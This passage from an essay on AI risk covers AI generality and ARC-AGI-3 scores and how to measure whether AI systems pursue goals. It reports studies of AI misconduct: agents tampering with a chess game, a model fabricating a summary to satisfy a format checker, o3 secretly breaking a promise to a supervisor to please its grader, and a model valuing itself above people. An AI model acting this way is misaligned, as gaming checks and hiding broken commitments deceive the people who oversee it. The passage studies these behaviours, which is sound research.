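In 2025 Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a study that shows how much control depends on limiting a system to L(s), the legal moves in position s. They told language-model agents to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. AlphaZero had the same objective, but it could only make moves. These agents could also run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so in effect they chose from L(s) plus everything else the computer would let them do.

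Some language models tampered with the chess game instead of playing it. In results that Palisade released in February 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview tried this without any hint in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek's R1, also without a hint, tried in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The opposing chess engine kept choosing legal moves in whatever position it received.

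Nobody had told the agents to play fairly, so perhaps they took the task as a puzzle in which anything was allowed. Malmqvist (2025), in *Winning at All Cost*, provides some support for this reading. He described a hopeless game of noughts and crosses to three language models and asked each what it would do. The opponent already had two ways to complete a line, and the model could block only one. When the instructions only gave the aim of winning, o1 and R1 never proposed tampering, and o3-mini did so 6% of the time. When the instructions added that the player always finds a creative way to win, the models proposed tampering between 63% and 81% of the time. When told never to consider a losing move, the models quit the game more than half the time. The models only said what they would do, and the description listed tampering among the available actions, which may have suggested it to them.

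Wording can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models for specification gaming, which means scoring well through actions that the designers or users did not intend. They used eight settings, most unrelated to programming. In one, a model had to summarise a set of articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the scoring program checked only the format of its answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. Every frontier model in the study gamed the task at least some of the time in most settings. Explicit instructions against gaming reduced the rate considerably, but not to zero.

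The same study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later model gamed more often, by between 32% and 170%. AlphaZero also learned by reinforcement, from a score that recorded only who won. But no chess move can alter the scoring, so AlphaZero could raise its score only by playing better chess. The language models studied all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave quite differently. The difference between L(s) and L(s) plus C remains, though, for any agent that can use the computer it runs on.

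### How machines became safer

Unlike chess engines, most useful machines operate outside games, and they kill many people. Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025 and remain the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The death rate fell by 21% between 2011 and 2025, even though the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles.

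People achieved this by studying how crashes happen and changing what they could. The approach that governments endorsed in 2026 assumes that drivers will always make mistakes, and uses better roads, vehicles and speed limits to try to keep the force of a crash survivable. Results are worse where countries have done less of this. Deaths fell by 36% in the organization's European region but rose by 17% in its African region. Learning to live safely with cars has taken decades of work and is still far from complete.

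Aviation has a more demanding version of the same process. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both had a flight-control system called MCAS. The *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2020) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains that MCAS adjusts the aircraft's pitch to improve its handling in certain conditions. In each crash, a faulty sensor misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and MCAS responded by pushing the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash.

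According to AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA's remedy included software to limit MCAS, a cockpit alert for a faulty sensor, new wiring and changes to pilot training. Airlines also had to test the sensors on each aircraft and make a readiness flight before returning it to service, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, and losses that large give every manufacturer a reason to find faults before its customers do.

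Financial software can fail much faster than an aircraft. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital tried to fill 212 customer orders, but its software sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the failure to two mistakes. Knight had left an unused function in the program after a change in 2005 made it defective. Then, in July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, which brought the function back into use. It could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. Knight lost over $460 million and nearly went bankrupt (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

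Knight had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that the firm had mostly checked that its existing controls worked, instead of asking what would happen if the software malfunctioned. Besides the fine, Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its procedures. As with the 737 MAX, the machine was only part of the problem, and people could correct both the machine and the organisation around it.

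### Passive and adversarial damage

Carlsmith points out that when a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive, however terrible. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up crew. A capable AI system that sought power and had the wrong objectives would work against the people who wanted to correct it. Carlsmith argues that harm from systems that do not seek power is easier to limit, because they have only the power people have already given them and won't try to keep it.

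MCAS is a hard case for this distinction because it seemed to fight the pilots. On the Lion Air flight, the first of the two to crash, the crew repeatedly raised the nose and the software repeatedly pushed it down again. But MCAS was giving a fixed response to a false reading and had no representation of the pilots. The day before, another crew on the same aircraft had encountered the same fault, cut the power to the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely. The software did not look for another way to bring the nose down, so the damage was passive in Carlsmith's sense.

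Several ordinary engineering habits, such as testing a product and assuming that it will behave the same way in use, work only if damage is passive. Volkswagen broke that assumption when it sold diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution until the test was over. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but Carlsmith describes a case where nobody did. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to multiply faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop multiplying during it. When Ofria varied the test to disguise it, they evolved to act at random, so some still passed.

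Backup systems rely on a similar assumption. If two sensors each fail on one flight in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both will fail together on only one flight in 100 million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid for faults such as wear or a bird strike, but not if something is looking for a way to defeat both sensors at once, because the failures are then no longer independent. Engineers also trust warnings and records because these machines don't tamper with them. Knight's software did nothing to suppress those 97 emails, and a flight recorder doesn't alter its data to hide a fault.

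Learning from accidents depends most of all on the damage being passive. More than four months passed between the two 737 MAX crashes, while other aircraft of the same type kept flying. The second crash killed 157 people, but the delay did not make the fleet any harder to ground. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI system to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory, since both could become harder to contain while people work out what went wrong. Unlike the virus, the AI system would also be acting on a plan.

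Engineers have some experience with intelligent opponents. Banks expect thieves, and Carlsmith names computer security as perhaps the closest existing model for the problem, because it involves anticipating an adversary's strategies. Society has learned to live with hackers, as a defender of the coexistence argument could reasonably point out, but hackers have human abilities and the police can arrest them. Even so, computer security is not a solved problem, which makes it a much less reassuring precedent than calculators.

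## Generality: how far AI has moved beyond narrow tasks

A narrow AI system can't get anything done outside its domain, whatever its goals, and it can't respond when people act against it from outside that domain. Both limits protect people. A human hacker isn't limited in this way, and if one route into a bank's computers is blocked, can look for another, perhaps by phoning an employee and posing as a colleague. Legg and Hutter remark in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Garry Kasparov would still be formidable if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

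Narrow machines can still cause harm, as Knight Capital's faulty trading software did. But narrowness is a good protection against losing control of a machine, and people can rely on it without knowing anything about the machine's goals or inner workings. We should therefore ask how narrow AI still is.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The agent and the environment act in turn, with the environment answering each action with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Most games, puzzles and jobs fit this format.

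Their formula adds up an agent's performance across environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for much more than complex ones. The weighted sum, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

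Suppose E contained only a guessing game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 bits. (The real figures would be much larger.) A specialist that earns the full reward at chess and nothing in the guessing game scores 2^(−10) × 1, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in the guessing game and a tenth of it at chess scores 2^(−3) × 0.5 + 2^(−10) × 0.1, or about 0.063. That is about 64 times the specialist's score, even though the specialist would easily beat the generalist at chess.

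Most of that gap comes from the weights. If the two environments counted equally, the specialist would average 0.5 and the generalist only 0.3. But if we add eight more environments in which the specialist collects nothing and the generalist collects half, still weighted equally, the specialist falls to 0.1 and the generalist rises to 0.46. The specialist would then come out ahead only if chess carried more than about 36% of the total weight. So the choice of weights can decide a comparison over two environments, but over many, a chess machine scores higher only if the weights heavily favor chess.

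Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. If an intelligence test shows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights. In practice, no program can compute K exactly for every environment, and Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a working test.

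Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence was not meant to rank systems by danger. They describe a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it has seen, what it did and what reward followed. It repeats the most rewarding action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. By their formula, this program is more intelligent than Deep Blue because it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment, yet it would be no threat to anybody. Breadth matters for safety only when a system is also competent in environments that give it some power over people. The physicist Anthony Aguirre accordingly looks for danger in systems that combine generality with high ability and autonomy.

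### Whether general intelligence is a single quantity

Kelly argues that such a formula has nothing to measure. In The Technium, Kelly asks the reader to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, and says that no scientific evidence supports any such ranking. Kelly also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything, like a Swiss army knife, will do each thing worse than a machine built for it.

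Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a more careful argument. They accept that general intelligence exists in the sense of an ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as similar to theirs. But they deny that anyone can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another list with different weights would be just as plausible and could give a very different result. They also point out that people are narrow, since nearly all of a person's plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

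I think they are right about the number, and the two-environment example above shows why: changing the weights reversed the ranking.

Narrowness protects people when a system lacks particular abilities, such as finding another route after someone blocks the first, writing software, or persuading a person to help. A system can have all of these abilities and still be very bad at folding towels. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on giving the system an overall score. There may be no answer to whether it is "more intelligent than a human" overall, but that wouldn't make people any safer.

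Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns against expecting AI to become like a normal human before it becomes superhuman. AI could surpass people in many abilities while remaining bad at things any adult can do. On their view, the absence of a humanlike machine is therefore no reason for comfort, since one might never appear.

Kelly's trade-off is a better objection, since chess engines beat language models at chess. However, a general system can use a specialised one, as an accountant uses a calculator, and may be able to write one when needed. Kelly may be right that no single machine will do everything better than people, but people could lose control of AI without such a machine.

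### ARC-AGI-3

Any test that people prepare for measures preparation as well as generality. The ARC-AGI series, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is designed to avoid this by using problems the test-taker has not seen before. The third version came out in March 2026 and consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win.

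The designers left out words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". They also checked that the games differed by asking whether one program could solve two of them while being less than half as long as two separate programs. The idea is similar to Legg and Hutter's K. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. The official scores come from private games that are harder than the published ones and deliberately unlike them.

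Scores depend on how few actions the player needs. If a fairly efficient human completes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap on the credit for beating the human. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. A very low score can therefore mean that the AI completed some early levels slowly, and a score of 100% is well above what an ordinary person achieves.

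When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. In long games, the software also dropped the oldest moves from the record. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

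ARC Prize now reports results under two set-ups. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The adapted set-up also lets a model use the memory features its developer built. The figures below come from the foundation's launch paper, OpenAI, ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

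| Model | Date (2026) | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Under the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. About six months earlier, ARC Prize had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

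The standard set-up is fairer for comparing models, but the adapted one is more informative about safety, because people use these models with their memory features switched on.

The foundation's own experiments are a reason for caution in treating a score near 100% as evidence of generality. It hired researchers to write supporting software for a few of the games, then tried that software on others. With this software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another game. A clever strategy that people wrote for one sort of game can thus look like general ability in the model. For this reason, the official scores exclude software made specially for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents one such system, built around a freely available model, which reached 75.56% on a contest's public leaderboard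 using a single graphics processor.

Developers could also have trained their models on many similar games. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the first two ARC tests, intentionally or not. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering. Keeping games private makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life.

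Still, I doubt that practice explains much of the rise. The companies that lead on these games also make the models behind recent results in mathematics, which training on puzzle games would not produce. Faisal reports that these results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem with an outside force.

### Combining many tests into one score

Researchers have tried to summarise AI ability more broadly, despite the problem of weights. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that merges many existing tests. It estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each test, so that the model's predicted score is

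σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about one half. The method lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests, provided that other models link them. The scale itself is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

This approach would work badly if the tested abilities were unrelated, but one number per model predicts scores reasonably well. Kelly's picture of hundreds of separate specialised minds therefore does not describe language models, which have tended to improve at many things together. This result doesn't refute Chilson and Schwitzgebel, though, because the index covers only what people have chosen to test, mostly work that a computer can present and mark. A different choice of tests would give a different index.

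*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. There is no psychological basis for counting speed exactly as much as mathematics, so the totals deserve little weight. The separate scores are more informative. GPT-5 did very well at mathematics but got zero for storing new long-term memories. These results are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

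### Uneven abilities

In July, OpenAI found that memory was also the weak point of a model that could do original mathematics but kept losing track of a puzzle game. A person who can settle an open conjecture can generally remember the last five moves of a game.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call such a pattern "strange intelligence". They compare it with image-recognition programs, which can be reliable across a huge range of pictures and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Changes to a picture that are too slight for people to notice can cause such errors. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see, contrary to some critics' conclusion that the programs had learned nothing real about the objects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to human optical illusions, which nobody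 takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence. They reason the same way about impressive results, so a high IQ score is weak evidence of what else an AI system can do.

Performance also varies widely between models. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of static puzzles, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, scored 2.82%, while Anthropic's best model scored 97.7%. Most of the AI in ordinary products may therefore be much narrower than the best models.

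In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel wrote that even the best systems are poor at manual tasks and at interpreting everyday visual scenes reliably. The claim about manual tasks is more certain, since a language model has no hands and robotics is a separate problem. ARC Prize is designing a fourth test around what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. Given the recent proofs, that gap may be smaller than the name suggests.

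Some weaknesses disappear without any change to the model. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from better handling of its own notes and reasoning. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run code while it played. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. It then checked its predictions against what happened. Astra avoided Kelly's trade-off between general and specialised machines by writing the specialised programs itself.

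### How much protection is left

Outside computers, AI systems are still narrow enough to need people for most physical work, which gives people considerable protection. The need for experiments would also slow down even a very general system. In The Technium, Kelly criticizes "thinkism", the belief that progress requires only more intelligence. He argues that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age without a great many experiments, which take time. However, AI's need for human labor protects people less than it seems to, because a system that can write a persuasive message and send a payment can get people to do physical work for it.

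For work on a computer, I think the narrowness of AI offers little protection from the most advanced models. The same model can write software, prove theorems, hold a conversation and learn an unfamiliar game, and being weak in some areas no longer limits it to a single task. People could defeat Deep Blue by changing the rules of chess. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost exactly that situation by giving a system rules it has never seen and counting how many moves it needs to succeed, and the best models now need fewer than most people. A security team would be a much harder opponent than these games, which wait for the player's next move and have nobody trying to make the player fail.

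Kelly's reassurance was reasonable for the machines of 2017 and still applies to a calculator, but it is a poor guide to the leading models of 2026. AI's growing generality doesn't affect LeCun's reassurance, because he never expected AI to stay narrow. When Astra could run its own code in the maze game, it used its considerable range of abilities to win, and ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to get out of the restricted environment.

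## Goals: what it means for an AI system to have them, and what tests show

LeCun says that nobody is building an urge to dominate into AI, but whether that is reassuring depends on where an AI system's goals come from. AlphaZero could pursue only the goal its designers rewarded. Developers train frontier language models with rewards on many tasks, and millions of users then give the models other tasks. These models might end up pursuing something neither group asked for.

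### Assigned, rewarded and pursued goals

An assigned goal is what a user asks for. A rewarded goal is whatever earned a high score in training. A pursued goal is the outcome that best explains what the system does, including in situations its training did not cover.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that calculates sales tax, but one of the program's automatic tests mistakenly checks for a rate of 8% when the legal rate is 7%. An agent whose goal is to do what the user asked would program 7%, let the test fail and report the mistake, while an agent whose goal is to pass the tests would program 8%. The two agents would behave alike on every program whose tests are correct.

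An AI system can also pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent that learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning. It earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so nothing in the training favoured the goal the designers intended.

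Predicting which goal an agent will pick up is an open research problem. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in over 100 ways and tested them in more than 250 environments outside their training. They attribute much of the agents' behaviour in those environments to salient features.

LeCun is talking about what developers choose to build, which covers assigned and rewarded goals. Safety depends on pursued goals, which nobody can determine from a system's instructions or scoring program. Identifying them requires evidence about the system itself.

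### Goals as explanations of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics, and the design stance uses knowledge of what the thing is built to do. The intentional stance treats the thing as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. Dennett often used the example of a chess computer. Nobody can follow all its calculations, but any decent player can predict that it will recapture after losing its queen. The intentional stance adds nothing for a calculator, because we can already predict everything it will display from knowing that it multiplies. For Dennett, having goals means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

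In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues, including Legg, turned this idea into a calculation. They compared two ways of describing a system. A device description states directly which output follows from which input. An agent description states what the system is trying to maximise and derives the outputs from that. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, given its behaviour b:

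P(agent | b) = P(b | agent) P(agent) / [P(b | agent) P(agent) + P(b | device) P(device)].

A mouse in a maze might turn toward the cheese at each of five junctions. If describing the mouse as an agent gives each turn a probability of 0.9, the whole run has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Under the description of a device that turns at random, the probability is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Starting from even odds between the two descriptions, the probability that the mouse is an agent is about 95%. But if the cheese was on the left each time, describing the mouse as a device that always turns left predicts the run even better. The experimenter has to move the cheese to tell this device from an agent. Each new position adds a case to the device description, while "goes to the cheese" stays the same length.

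Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2024) compare a goal with chance instead of with a rival device. They suppose that a system chooses each option a with probability proportional to e^(βU(a)). U(a) is how well the option serves the goal, and β is how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 the system chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best option almost every time. The score is the average of

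ln(q / q₀),

where q is the probability that this model gives to the option the system actually took, and q₀ is its probability under random choice. They set β to whatever value predicts best. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

Take a mouse that chooses between two passages and picks the one with the cheese 90% of the time. The best value of β makes q equal to 0.9 for that passage and 0.1 for the other, while q₀ is 0.5 for both. The score per decision is

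0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats.

A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always picks the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. These scores add up over repeated choices. If the mouse picks the cheese in nine of ten choices, that record is about 40 times as likely under the cheese hypothesis as under chance.

The maximum score rises with the number of options, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect, so AlphaZero scores zero for staying switched on, no matter how highly it scores for winning at chess.

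### Separating goals from ability

A mouse with a blocked nose might badly want cheese and still choose the wrong passage half the time. It would score zero, even though it lacks only the ability to find the cheese.

Tom Everitt and colleagues dealt with this in 2025 by measuring how much of its ability a language model uses toward a task. They tested each skill the task requires separately, calculated how well a model with those skills could do on the whole task, and compared that with how well it actually did. In one task, the model built towers from blocks whose heights it could measure only roughly, so doing well required patient measuring. Suppose a model with the tested skills could average 80 points, while random play earns 20. If the model actually averages 50, it is using half of its usable ability, since (50 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.5.

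Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities. Encouragement in the prompt helped only moderately. A model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and was distinct from its performance. These models are now old, and a low score is little reassurance, because a model could use only part of its ability on the user's task and all of it on something else.

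*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to move one square at a time to a goal square on grids that ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes. It saw the whole grid as text. It chose the best available move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no significant difference. The agent that ran past the coin would have failed such a test, because its habit depended on direction.

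The model pursued the goal less consistently when the grid contained a key. If a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt did not fully override this association. If so, training had left the model with a slight tendency to pursue something that the user had not asked for and that did not help.

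To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that reads information from a model's internal activity. The probe correctly identified what was in about 70% of the squares, and its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this recovered map. Of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid, about 58% were right on the recovered map. Many of the model's errors therefore look like those of a system heading for the goal with an inaccurate map.

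Some of those matches must be luck, since an open grid often has two equally good moves. Finding information in a network also doesn't show that the network uses it. The model's choices changed only when the researchers directly altered the internal activity of every layer at once. The study gives reasonable evidence that a small model pursues an assigned goal, but LeCun's critics worry about goals that nobody assigned.

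### Consistent preferences

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such goals in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving an animal, and checked whether the choices fitted together. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no stable ranking. If the choices do fit, each outcome x can have a utility with an average μ and some spread σ, and the chance that the model prefers x to y is

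Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two averages are the same.

More capable models made choices that fitted this pattern better. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as a model valuing itself above people. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, even though developers didn't specify them.

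The same year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell objected that results of this kind can depend heavily on the format of the question. For example, rankings of human lives by country largely disappeared when a model could answer that it valued both lives equally. A forced choice makes a very slight leaning, or a habit of picking the first option, look like a preference.

Stating a preference is also different from acting on it. Language models learn from a large amount of human writing about what matters, so it would be surprising if their stated preferences had no order. But a model can consistently say it would rather save ten lives than one without doing anything to save them. Mazeika's results are therefore weaker evidence of what an agent will do during a long task than of what models will say. Even so, people should want to know what models will say before letting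 them give advice or make decisions.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning gives a clearer reason to expect a particular goal that nobody assigned. Researchers use "grader" for whatever scores a model's attempts in training. A model could learn to do good work, or it could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is broader than specification gaming, since a model could learn one trick for passing tests without representing a grader.

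Ordinary tests cannot detect reward-seeking, because when the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeker both behave honestly. Telling a model in the prompt that its grader wants something else doesn't work well either, because a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues, who work mainly at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what its grader rewards and what somebody else prefers.

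They trained two copies of each model. In one experiment, the documents for the first copy described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the second copy, they swapped the two. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f),

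where R is how often the model does f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. (For most comparisons, the researchers used a logarithmic version that works better when R is near 0 or 1.) The second authority is necessary because a helpful model that knew only the grader's taste might assume that everyone shared it.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one transcript, the late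 version recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that graders usually check whether the tests pass, and broke the promise without telling the supervisor.

The same thing happened with matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more strongly with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional European law. Training had comparatively little effect when the conflict was between two of these and didn't involve the grader. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders specifically, not just better at absorbing invented documents.

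The method has weaknesses. Højmark and colleagues checked it on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The growth in o3's gap was also smaller and less certain on some tasks than on others. In addition, o3 is an old model by late-2026 standards, and the versions in the study were never released to the public.

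vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project, and Olmo probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results may be right. At the least, reinforcement learning does not always produce an effect large enough for this method to detect.

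However, newer systems show signs of it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is better evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the model was using the representation to earn reward.

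A reward-seeking model could be convenient for a while, because it will behave well wherever an accurate grader is present and so look trustworthy in tests. But its good behaviour depends on the grader, much as the Volkswagen's low emissions depended on the official test. Further training might only teach it more about what graders look for. Højmark and colleagues add that a model might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification. Their measure does not distinguish these two kinds of model, which could behave very differently when nobody is grading.

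### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

Training can encourage a model to think about its grader even though developers do not reward it for doing so. Similarly, an animal breeder who selects for one trait also gets whatever other traits tend to come with it.

The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this precisely. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait T after one round of selection is

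ΔT = Cov(w, T) / w̄,

where w is how strongly selection favours each individual and w̄ is its average. The covariance, Cov(w, T), is positive when individuals with the trait tend to do better. The reason they do better does not appear in the equation.

Suppose a model starts half of its attempts at a task by working out how someone will check the answer. The checker sees only the answers, so it never rewards this habit directly, but it accepts 60% of the attempts with the habit and 40% of the others. T is 1 for an attempt with the habit and 0 for one without. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, w, the covariance of T and w is 0.05 and the average of w is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives a rise of 0.1, from 50% of attempts to 60%. If nothing else changes, the habit reaches 69% after a second round and 77% after a third.

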